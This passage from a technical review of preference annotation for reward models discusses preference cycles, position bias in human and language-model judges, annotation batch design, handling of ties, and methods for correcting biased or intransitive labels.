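Much of the gap between these studies may come from what they counted. Gupta and Kumar divided the number of cycles by the total number of triads. Jahan and colleagues call a triad "not testable" if, for example, B beats both A and C, because the remaining comparison can't create a cycle. Tripathi and colleagues looked at cases where A beats B and B beats C. If the latter two studies left out the other triads, their rates have a smaller denominator.

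It is possible to convert between the two measures. If the labels A, B and C are random, B is in the middle of a consistent ranking a third of the time, and only then do the first two verdicts form a chain such as A over B and B over C. The first two verdicts in a cycle always form a chain. So if a share ρ of all triads are cycles,

rate among chains = ρ / [(1 − ρ)/3 + ρ] = 3ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A judge that guesses would have a rate of 25% by the first measure and 50% by the second. Converting the reported rates gives:

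| Study | Judge | Reported rate | Equivalent share of all triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Gupta and Kumar | four judges | 0.8% to 4.1% | 0.8% to 4.1% |

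The studies roughly agree on this reading, but neither of the first two papers states its denominator clearly. If those denominators include all triads, the original differences are real.

Other differences remain after the conversion. Tripathi and colleagues counted every case where A failed to beat C, which would include ties if the judge could declare them. The closeness of the responses also matters, because a judge has fewer chances to err with one excellent answer and two poor ones than with three similar summaries. All these judges are models from 2025 or earlier, so the models developers use at the end of 2026 may behave differently.

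Even the highest converted rate is well below the 16% that human errors might produce. This lower rate doesn't show that the models are better judges than humans, because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Position effects in language-model judges

Display order is a larger problem for these judges than cycles. In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film, and saw each pair in both orders. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analyzed the 27 runs that recorded which position the model chose. He counted an item as decided by order if the model picked the same position both times. The share of such items ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%.

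Noise alone could explain a share of up to 50%, but not 84%. The direction of the choices is better evidence of a position effect. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 chose it only 11% of the time in another. When the researchers repeated the GPT-3.5 test the same day, the model chose the first text 49% of the time, so a correction estimated from one run may not fit the next.

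Position matters most when a model has little other reason to choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, in 14% of pairs that involved a trade-off, and in 42% of pairs where the options were matched. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models put at least 95% of their probability on one of the two labels, on average. The shoppers choosing among identical stockings also favored one position, but much less strongly.

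The models chose between numbers instead of written responses, and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found a similar pattern in models choosing from up to 20 options. Reordering the options changed more than a third of answers when the model's certainty was below 0.8, but only 7% when it was 0.999 or higher.

Accuracy is a poor measure of position effects. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, agreement with the human labels fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. These are net changes, so they can be small even if many verdicts reversed.

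A position effect can also hide cycles. If a researcher lists the responses and always shows the earlier one first, a judge that always picks the response shown first will produce a ranking with no cycles, in the same order as the list. In the study by Liu, Guo and colleagues, Mistral 7B's choices had no cycles in 95.1% of sets of five summaries, but its verdict stayed the same after a swap for only 59.9% of pairs. Gupta and Kumar don't describe swapping the order, so position effects may have lowered their cycle rates too.

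The same list can create cycles if the judge uses position only to decide close pairs. Suppose A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and the list runs C, B, A. The judge picks C over B and B over A because the first is listed earlier in each pair, but picks A over C because the difference in quality is large enough to notice. This is Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, with position as the second attribute.

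Liu, Guo and colleagues found that all ten models they tested were less transitive in comparing summaries when asked to reason before answering. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of five-summary sets without a cycle fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. The researchers suggest that the standards used in the reasoning varied from pair to pair. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not apply to newer ones trained to reason at length.

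### Language models that rate instead of choosing

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a language model is easier to mislead when it compares two responses than when it rates each one separately. They took the response a judge had ranked lower and had another model rewrite it in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by their ratings.

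Some of this difference could arise because ratings are insensitive, since a method that usually produces ties won't often change its result. When two responses followed their formatting instructions equally well, the ratings were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges choosing between them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. The tied ratings were correct, though, because the judges were asked to assess only the formatting.

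A further test used responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions. When neither response had been rewritten, judges usually identified the better one, whether they chose between the two or rated them. Making the worse response more assertive made their choices much less accurate, particularly when it broke only one or two instructions, but hardly affected the accuracy of their ratings.

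This doesn't contradict the finding that experts on Chinese painting agreed more closely when choosing than when rating, because choices can contain less random error than ratings and still be easier to bias. The test doesn't show that people would be as easily swayed by an assertive tone.

Tripathi and colleagues also had judges rank three responses at a time and then replaced the third with a different one. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the third response came first or last. Some of the reversals may be random, because the experiment did not have the judges rank the same three responses again. These results are still more direct evidence than the decoy experiments with products, since the judges compared written responses.

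### One order with noise, or several orders?

A language model might produce cycles because it switches between rankings, like the annotator who thinks about accuracy, clarity and brevity in turn. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

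Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models compared each pair several times under each of four wordings and in both display orders. The researchers replaced the labels "A" and "B" with random letters so that a preference for particular labels would not affect the results.

They first tested strong stochastic transitivity, which any single set of scores with ordinary random noise should satisfy. For three items ranked A, B, C by their average share of wins, the violation is

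max[P(A over B), P(B over C)] − P(A over C)

or zero if this is negative. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 65%, the violation is 15 percentage points.

Limited data will produce some violations even if the condition holds. To estimate how many, they fitted a curve in which a larger gap in average wins never lowers the chance of winning, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. This is more flexible than testing the Bradley-Terry model, because the curve can otherwise have any shape.

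Violations exceeded this baseline in nearly all combinations of model and task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations also exceeded the baseline within every fixed combination of wording and display order. For jokes, the typical excess ranged from 1.1 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B to 5.8 for OLMo 3 7B.

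Chawla and colleagues conclude that neither wording nor display order explains the violations. The test rules out wording more convincingly than order. In their fixed-order conditions, whichever item comes earlier in the list always appears first, or always second. Imagine that A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the list runs C, A, B, and the first item gets a bonus of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model then gives:

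| Comparison | Earlier item always first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 62% |
| B over C | 50% | 62% |
| A over C | 62% | 72% |

In the fixed order, position alone creates a violation of 11 points, so it could explain some of the excess in the fixed-order analysis. Averaging the two orders removes this violation. The main analysis averages them but also combines the four wordings, which could explain some of its excess. Averaging both orders for a single wording would be a cleaner test.

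To see whether several rankings could explain the choices, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. For each comparison, the model picks one set at random, with some sets more likely than others. With probability α it then guesses, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry model, so

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

They summarize the result as an effective number of orders, which is 1 if one set of scores has all the weight and 2 if two sets share it equally. For jokes, this number was 1 for two models and between 1.6 and 3.5 for the other five, but the fitting procedure worked poorly for two of those five.

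More flexible models nearly always fit better, so the researchers also tested predictions for pairs they had left out of the fitting. In most cases, models with several orders predicted these pairs at least as well as models with one. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. Jokes are the closest of the four tasks to judging responses, so these results give little evidence that several orders would help predict a judge's choices between texts.

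Switching between several orders also doesn't explain all the violations. In about a third of the combinations, the fitted model needed only one order, or very nearly one, yet excess violations still averaged 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 in the rest. Errors that affect particular pairs could cause violations without switching, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate such errors from switching.

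Some of the fitted orders look more like confusion about a single item than a different point of view. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in the main one. Jokes and written responses have no equivalent of census data to show whether a second order reflects a different taste or a mistake.

### What carries over to people

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to human answers about the runaway car. Under the main order, which had 59% of the weight, children and pregnant women tended to be protected. Under another, which had 26%, doctors and executives tended to be protected. These answers come from many people, so they are not evidence that any one person switches between orders.

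Both people and language models are least consistent on close pairs, as the kidney experiment and the portfolio choices show.

The size of the effects in language models doesn't carry over to human annotators. Many of the models favored one position far more strongly than the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference did. People may also remember earlier answers or tire, while a model that receives each pair in a fresh prompt does neither.

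People would probably switch between rankings differently from language models, too. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings because it learned from text by millions of authors and feedback from many annotators, and they assume that it picks one again for each comparison. An annotator is more likely to keep the same criterion for several pairs, so their answers could be consistent within each session and form cycles only when a researcher combines answers from different days.

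## Designing an annotation task that reveals and reduces these effects

A developer could fill the gap in the human evidence from its own annotation, because most of the necessary checks fit inside an ordinary batch of labels. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 labels from 50 annotators, each of whom makes 200 comparisons in five weekly sessions of 40. The batch could look like this:

| Part of the batch | Labels | Effect it isolates | Cost |
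|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, original instructions | 6,600 | position effect | none |
| Ordinary pairs, reworded instructions | 2,000 | effect of wording | none, unless the new wording is worse |
| 300 complete triads, each judged by one annotator | 900 | cycles | 600 fewer prompts |
| Repeats with the sides kept | 250 | random error | 250 labels |
| Repeats with the sides flipped | 250 | agreement that comes from position | 250 labels |

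The first time a pair appears, the developer randomly chooses which response goes on which side, and every annotator sees the pairs in a different random order. Annotators also say how strong each preference is, which takes a few seconds and shows which pairs they find close. The developer records who answered, when, how quickly, and which response was on which side.

Only the repeats add no new usable labels, and they make up 5% of the batch. The triads produce 900 usable labels, but from 300 prompts instead of 900, so the batch covers 8,900 prompts. Each annotator uses the reworded instructions for one randomly chosen session. Repeats always keep the original wording, because otherwise a changed answer could come from either the wording or random error.

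Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every label would be expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items can be informative. They don't say how small the set can be, which depends on the size of the effect.

### How small an effect the batch can detect

The calculations here use the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If the first response wins a share p of comparisons, the number needed to tell p from one half is

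n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Detecting a first-position share of 46.7%, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, takes about 1,800 decided comparisons. This batch has 9,500 first-time comparisons, enough to detect a share of 48.6%. But one annotator's 200 comparisons are only enough to reliably detect a split of about 60 to 40.

The formula treats all labels as independent. If the share of first-position choices varies across annotators with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the developer wants to generalize to other annotators, the smallest detectable shift rises from 1.4 to 2.4 points. If only ten annotators produced the same number of labels, it would be 4.7 points.

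If test-retest agreement is 68%, the 250 repeats that keep the sides the same will measure it to within about 6 points, which puts the error rate e between about 0.15 and 0.25. The flipped repeats show how much of that agreement comes from position. As with two wordings, the gap between agreement on same-side repeats and agreement on flipped repeats is the square of the change in choice probability, here caused by swapping the sides. The smallest gap that 250 repeats of each kind can reliably detect is 12 points, which corresponds to a change of about 34 points in the chance of choosing a response. Flipped repeats are therefore useful for finding annotators who agree with themselves mainly because they favor one side, but they can't measure a small side preference.

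A developer can also use the repeats to test whether annotators reverse slight preferences more often than strong ones. Confirming a gap as large as the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (74% agreement versus 59%) takes about 150 repeats for each kind of preference.

For the wording test, the developer has to choose an outcome in advance, such as how often annotators pick the longer response. Comparing 2,000 labels with 6,600 can detect a shift of about 3.6 percentage points. A test based on length would miss changes in choices that are unrelated to length.

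Cycles are much harder to study. If e is 0.2 and an annotator judges 100 independent triads, errors alone will produce about 16 cycles, with a standard deviation of 3.7. An annotator stands out only with more than about 23 cycles, and about one in 50 would exceed that by chance. An annotator would need truly cyclic preferences on about 30% of triads to have an 80% chance of exceeding it. Judging 100 triads takes 300 comparisons, more than anyone makes in this batch. The triads must also come from different prompts, because triads that share a comparison are not independent.

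The batch's 300 triads can only describe the annotators as a group. Errors alone should produce about 48 cycles. Allowing for the uncertainty in e, more than about 62 cycles would be evidence that some preferences are truly cyclic. There would be a good chance of seeing that many if annotators had cyclic preferences on about 19% of triads. If the true figure is 5%, near the top of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's estimates for gambles, detecting it would take over 3,300 triads, which would fill the entire batch.

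Repeating whole triads is more efficient, because errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. Detecting the same 5% then takes about 1,060 triads, each judged twice, or 6,400 labels. That is still far more than a developer would collect for a routine check, so a routine batch can rule out very frequent cycles but not occasional ones.

### Leaving time to forget

Repeating a comparison too soon measures the annotator's recall. If e is 0.2 and annotators remember and copy 30% of their earlier answers, agreement between the first and repeated answers rises from 68% to 78%. The retest formula would then give an e of 0.13 instead of 0.2.

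Annotators may remember the text of a repeated pair even if its sides are flipped. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reports that survey respondents who are reminded of an earlier answer tend to say that it still applies. An annotation form should therefore never show the previous choice when it repeats a pair.

Weekly sessions make it easy to delay a repeat. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks, so a pair from the first week could return in the third. The developer could also vary the delay at random. If agreement is much higher after a day than after two weeks, annotators may be remembering their earlier answers, or they may have changed their minds over the longer interval. Five hundred repeats are slightly too few to reliably detect even the 10-point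 drop that losing all memory would cause in the example above.

### Triads instead of repeats

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes judging annotators' consistency by how often their choices are transitive, instead of by repeating comparisons. This requires no second session or duplicate labels, and it avoids lengthening the task, which could make annotators tired or careless.

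The main problem with measuring transitivity is that random answers often look consistent. An annotator who tosses a coin for every choice will be transitive in 75% of triads, so Amidei considers the measure unsuitable when annotators have to pick a winner. If annotators can also declare a tie and choose among the three answers with equal probability, they will be transitive in 48% of triads, because 13 of the 27 patterns are transitive. But if they answer at random and declare a tie only 10% of the time, rather than a third of the time, that figure rises to 67%.

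Triads also carry less information about random error than repeats do. When e is 0.2, about two and a half triads estimate the error rate as precisely as one repeat. More importantly, the triad estimate is valid only if annotators have no real cycles, and whether they do is one of the things the developer wants to find out. Amidei adds that the measure is less suitable for vague criteria such as overall quality, because annotators may switch between aspects.

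Unlike repeats that keep the sides the same, triads can expose an annotator who always picks the left-hand response. If the sides are assigned at random, a quarter of that annotator's triads will be cycles.

Amidei also suggests that once an annotator is known to be consistent, software could skip any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones. If the annotator preferred A to B and B to C, it would record A over C without asking. This requires fewer labels but makes cycles impossible to observe. For the three responses about the tides, the software would record the least accurate response as preferred to the most accurate one, although the annotator would have chosen the opposite.

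### Training people to fit the model

None of these checks changes how annotators choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this, to make people's choices better match the formula that a reward model assumes.

Their participants compared short routes in a simple computer game, where a van drives around a grid. Each move costs a point, or two on brick, and a coin earns one. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. The researchers taught everyone these values first, so they knew exactly what participants were supposed to care about. They then tried to steer choices towards one of two rules:

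- The score rule favors the route that has earned more points so far.
- The prospects rule favors the route that leaves the higher possible final score, counting both the points so far and the best that the van could still do.

A route that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination may win under the first rule and lose under the second.

In the first experiment, the form showed the relevant numbers beside each route, without telling participants to use them. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the numbers and practiced using it to choose, with feedback. A follow-up gave the same training but then asked about a different game, set in space. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the group steered toward the score rule saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group steered toward the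 prospects rule saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | Participants per group | Score rule | Prospects rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
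| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All six increases were statistically significant, but the two small decreases were not. Showing the numbers worked best, but it isn't possible in real annotation because the developer doesn't know the annotator's scores. Training is possible, though it roughly doubled the time participants needed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the best possible final score and then learning a second game was too tiring, which would explain why that training didn't carry over.

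Rewording the question is easy, but its effect is hard to predict. In a further test with ten people per group, some squares sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. One question was meant to make people judge by results, but it instead made their choices fit the quality of the decisions significantly better.

The samples also provide weaker evidence than their size suggests. When ten people make 50 choices each, the 500 choices are not independent. The researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or choosing an obviously terrible route, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group that learned the score rule, but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned the prospects rule. Such uneven losses can make groups differ even if the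 researchers assigned people at random.

None of the participants judged text. The two rules differ because a route is one part of a longer task, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference mostly disappears when a language model gives a single response. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about ordinary annotation. Still, the experiments show that the form and the question can change a large share of choices even when everyone has learned the same values.

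### Measuring preferences or shaping them

An obvious objection is that a developer who trains annotators to fit the Bradley-Terry model is no longer measuring their preferences. If annotators learn to always choose the shorter response, their choices will be transitive but will reflect only the instruction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values. That is convincing for the game, where the points are fixed. With text, a developer can observe an annotator's values only through the annotator's choices, and so can't check whether the values themselves have changed.

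In their own survey, people who learned the prospects rule gave it an average of 6.3 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those who learned the score rule gave theirs 4.2. The second group still followed their rule in about three quarters of their choices. This better fit between people and formula was not enough to improve the reward model. A model trained on that group's choices led to good driving less often than one trained on the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a lack of certain kinds of route in the data, and adding 50 artificial labels for such routes improved the results.

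No question wording is neutral. Annotators asked "Which path do you prefer?" must decide for themselves whether to judge the points or the prospects, and those asked "Which response is better?" must decide whether accuracy matters more than clarity. A clearer question might stop annotators from switching criteria without overriding any settled preference.

It seems reasonable to tell annotators what to judge, but not to train them in consistency for its own sake. A developer who changes the question should keep a randomly chosen group on the old one and ask annotators afterwards whether they agree with the new criterion. Success should mean higher agreement after a delay, or better results according to people who didn't receive the training. A closer fit to the Bradley-Terry model is weak evidence of success, because the training is designed to produce it.

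D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that developers already shape annotators' labels on a large scale. They compare RLHF both to a survey, because it collects people's judgments, and to content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. Developers tell annotators in advance what good behavior means, then filter out or merge their disagreements. The labels therefore partly reflect the instructions, so anyone assessing the labels needs to see those instructions.

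### Borrowing from survey research

D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards in several respects. For a single annotator, the most important is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Survey researchers test this before collecting data by asking a few people to explain how they understand each question, revising the questions, and then running a small pilot. An annotation team could do the same with "helpful", which might mean either informative or reassuring.

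Much of the other advice takes little effort to follow. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend using plain wording and showing definitions on the screen, because people seldom open links or hover over terms to read them. The InstructGPT form put extra information for three of its questions behind such links. Eckman and her colleagues also suggest recording how long each answer takes and asking people who rush to slow down. In surveys, such reminders worked without making people quit.

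Details of the annotation form can affect labels considerably. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which annotators labeled tweets using one of five forms. Across the forms, the share of tweets labeled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labeled hate speech from 27% to 34%. Asking about offensive language and hate speech on separate screens produced more labels of both kinds, and better models, than asking about them together.

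That result doesn't settle how to compare two responses. Separate questions make people consider each label, but Tversky's work and the television experiment suggest that asking those questions before the overall choice could encourage cycles and strengthen decoy effects. A sensible compromise is to ask for the overall choice first, then about accuracy, clarity and so on.

### Allowing ties or forcing a choice

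Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Others think having no opinion is a legitimate answer, and forcing people to invent one makes the data worse. Annotation tasks raise the same question about whether to allow ties. Lambert notes that Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models, has a tie button, while the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work has no tie option.

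Forcing a choice hides close pairs and lets position decide some of them. It may also make the statistical model appear to fit better than it does. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines usually exclude ties, and that this has probably biased the data towards the Bradley-Terry model, which does not allow ties.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people's real preferences include ties, forced choices will mislead the reward model about how strong preferences are. The size of the error depends on how often people would declare a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry,

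P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The chance that B wins has the same form with the scores exchanged, and the rest is the chance of a tie. With θ = 3, two equal responses tie half the time. If annotators who would have declared a tie toss a coin instead, a Bradley-Terry reward model will learn these differences:

| True score difference | A wins | Tie | B wins | A chosen when forced | Fitted difference |
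|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% | 83.4% | 1.61 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 97.1% | 3.51 |

The order is still correct, but small differences shrink by 23% and large ones by only 12%. This distortion is modest, even though these annotators would often declare ties. It becomes more serious if they break ties by a feature such as length instead of at random.

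Allowing ties can hide weak but real preferences, because someone who would choose A over B 60% of the time may call the pair a tie. Ties also reduce the number of decided comparisons. If annotators declare a tie in a quarter of cases, the developer needs 2,400 comparisons to get the 1,800 decided ones required for the position test.

People may not use the option much. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an experiment in which fewer than 3% of annotators chose "don't know" when offered it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times out of 500, and the trained groups only 3 and 9 times. But neither answer means quite the same as "equally good", and none of these annotators compared two long texts.

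A developer can get most of the benefit of both forcing a choice and allowing ties by asking two questions about every pair: which response the annotator would pick if they had to, and whether it is much better, slightly better or about the same. The first answer preserves weak preferences, and the second identifies ties. Annotators should answer both questions every time, because survey respondents learn to avoid answers that trigger extra questions. If only ties led to a follow-up, annotators would soon stop declaring them.

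## Correcting the labels or the reward model afterwards

A developer who already has the labels may be unable to redesign the form or go back to the annotators, but can still change how training uses the labels. Researchers have tried giving suspect labels less weight, deleting choices that form cycles, and replacing the single score with a model that can represent cycles or position effects. Nearly all their tests use language models or simulated annotators instead of people.

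### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, calculate β, the multiplier on the score difference, separately for every label instead of for every annotator. A language model reads the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. Then

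β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. The loss for the label becomes

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−β(s(chosen) − s(rejected)))]

On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues set θ to 0.4 and k to 30. A label with a D of 0.3 then has a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 has a β of 0.05. If the two responses have equal scores, the second label pushes the scores apart a twentieth as strongly as the first.

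In the Linda problem, most people say that an outspoken philosophy graduate is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three out of four labels favor the impossible answer, each with a D of 0.5, and the fourth favors the correct one, with a D of 0.3. If β is 1 for every label, the reward model scores the impossible answer 1.1 points higher. With the adjusted β values, it scores the correct answer about 2.6 points higher.

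Horter and colleagues tested this on problems designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, again with three biased labels for every correct one. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model chose the correct answer:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Same β for every label | about 2% |
| β adjusted for each label | 67.6% |

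Lowering β for every label made no difference, because multiplying all the score differences by the same number only changes the scale of the scores.

Horter and colleagues created their labels without annotators. They took textbook-style problems with known answers, paired the correct answer with the one that a particular bias favors, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The experiment shows that the method can recover the correct answers when a language model can largely work them out on its own, but not that it can find biased labels among real annotators' choices.

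The method fails when the language model can't detect the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected with over 85% accuracy, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Even this accuracy depended on 20 labeled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to reverse the model's verdicts where it was systematically wrong. The model also receives only text, so it can't detect that an annotator was tired or tends to choose the response on the left.

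A more basic problem is that the language model can override the annotators' choices. The value of D depends on which response the annotator chose, not just on whether the question invites a bias. This proved essential on a smaller dataset, where adjusting β by the question alone gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than a fixed β, while adjusting it by the chosen response gave 54.6%. But if the language model rates every choice of one response as unreliable and every choice of the other as reliable, the reward model mostly learns which response the language model rates higher. This is harmless for the Linda problem, but if the question is which of two poems is better, the supposed bias may only be a difference in taste.

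Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That kind of evidence exists for few ordinary prompts.

### Deleting choices until no cycle is left

Cycles offer another way to identify suspect labels, and this one doesn't require a model to judge the content. Suppose an annotator compares every pair among four responses and chooses A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D, C over D, and D over A. Two of the four triads are cycles: A, B and D, and A, C and D. The only comparison they share is D over A, so deleting that one choice removes both cycles, and no other single deletion does. It also breaks two ties in the number of wins minus losses:

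| Response | All six choices | Without D over A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers in the last column as rewards for training a language model, with another language model as the judge. Finding the fewest deletions can take too long for large sets, so the paper uses a shortcut that first builds a ranking. It places a response at the front if it has no losses against the unplaced responses, and at the back if it has no wins against them. If there is no such response, it places the one with the most wins minus losses next from the front. It then deletes every choice that contradicts the ranking. In the example, A and B tie for first place. Starting with A leads to one deletion, and starting with B leads to two.

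The deleted choice may be correct. If the annotator has a consistent ranking and an error rate of 20%, and every ranking was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 65% chance that D over A is an error. Under the same assumptions, if the annotator compared only three responses and the choices form a cycle, each choice has only a 40% chance of being an error, so there is no best one to delete.

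Larger sets of responses provide more evidence about each choice. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that 85% of the deleted choices were errors, compared with about 20% of all choices. But they gave every simulated judge a consistent ranking, so the simulations couldn't test what happens when a judge's actual preferences form a cycle.

They also propose the cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts for which the choices contain at least one cycle. With four responses per prompt, it ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% for random choices. When a prompt's choices contain a cycle, one or two of the four triads are cyclic, so these rates correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triads, similar to the rates other researchers found for language-model judges.

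A low rate of cycles does not show that a judge is good. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge four versions of its instructions. The version with the fewest cycles (2.3%) was the least accurate, at 76.8%, and the version with the most (6.7%) was the most accurate, at 85.7%. They explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, which leave fewer decided comparisons to form cycles.

The benefit for training was small. This table shows the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answers:

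| How the reward treats cycles | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1% |
| Leaves them in | 51.6% |
| Deletes choices at random to resolve them | 51.6% |
| Reverses choices instead of deleting them | 51.0% |
| Fits scores to all the choices by least squares | 52.5% |
| Deletes choices that contradict the ranking | 52.9% |

Removing the cycles improved the result by 1.3 points over leaving them in, but this gain could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), because each figure is an average of five runs that typically varied by about one point. Fitting scores to all the choices, without deleting any, did almost as well.

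Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, cleaned the data used to train a judge model. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 language models in both display orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Within each group of answers connected by cycles, the researchers ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped the labels that disagreed with this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. A smaller model trained on the cleaned data made judgments that put 50.5% of answers in cycles, compared with 64.3% for the same model trained on all the data. Dropping 20% of the labels at random had little effect.

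These percentages are far higher than the cycle incidence rates partly because Yu and colleagues treat a tie as a preference in both directions. If a judge prefers A to B but rates each as tied with C, all three answers count as part of a cycle. A judge who can't see small differences would often answer that way. The cleaned data made the model's verdicts more consistent, but raised agreement with human annotators only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

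### A different kind of consistency check

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe consistency checks on a much larger scale, but these test for agreement with trained reward models instead of transitivity. They kept 26 million of 40 million public preference pairs. In one check, a label is accepted if it agrees with their best reward model; otherwise, language models judge the pair again. Another check requires the label to agree with a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, and with either the language models or the best reward model.

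Both checks could still break up cycles as a side effect. A reward model that gives each response one score must disagree with at least one label in any cycle, and the checks could flip or remove that label. They can't distinguish cycles caused by error from cycles that reflect real preferences.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were probably wrong.

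A smaller test suggests that better judgment mattered more than automatic filtering. When language models filtered the labels without human examples to guide them, the score rose by only 0.1 points. When people checked the labels, the gain depended on what they had to work with:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
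| Also search engines, other tools and a detailed protocol | 3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, which could account for up to 0.6 points, but not for most of the last gain.

### If the cycle was real

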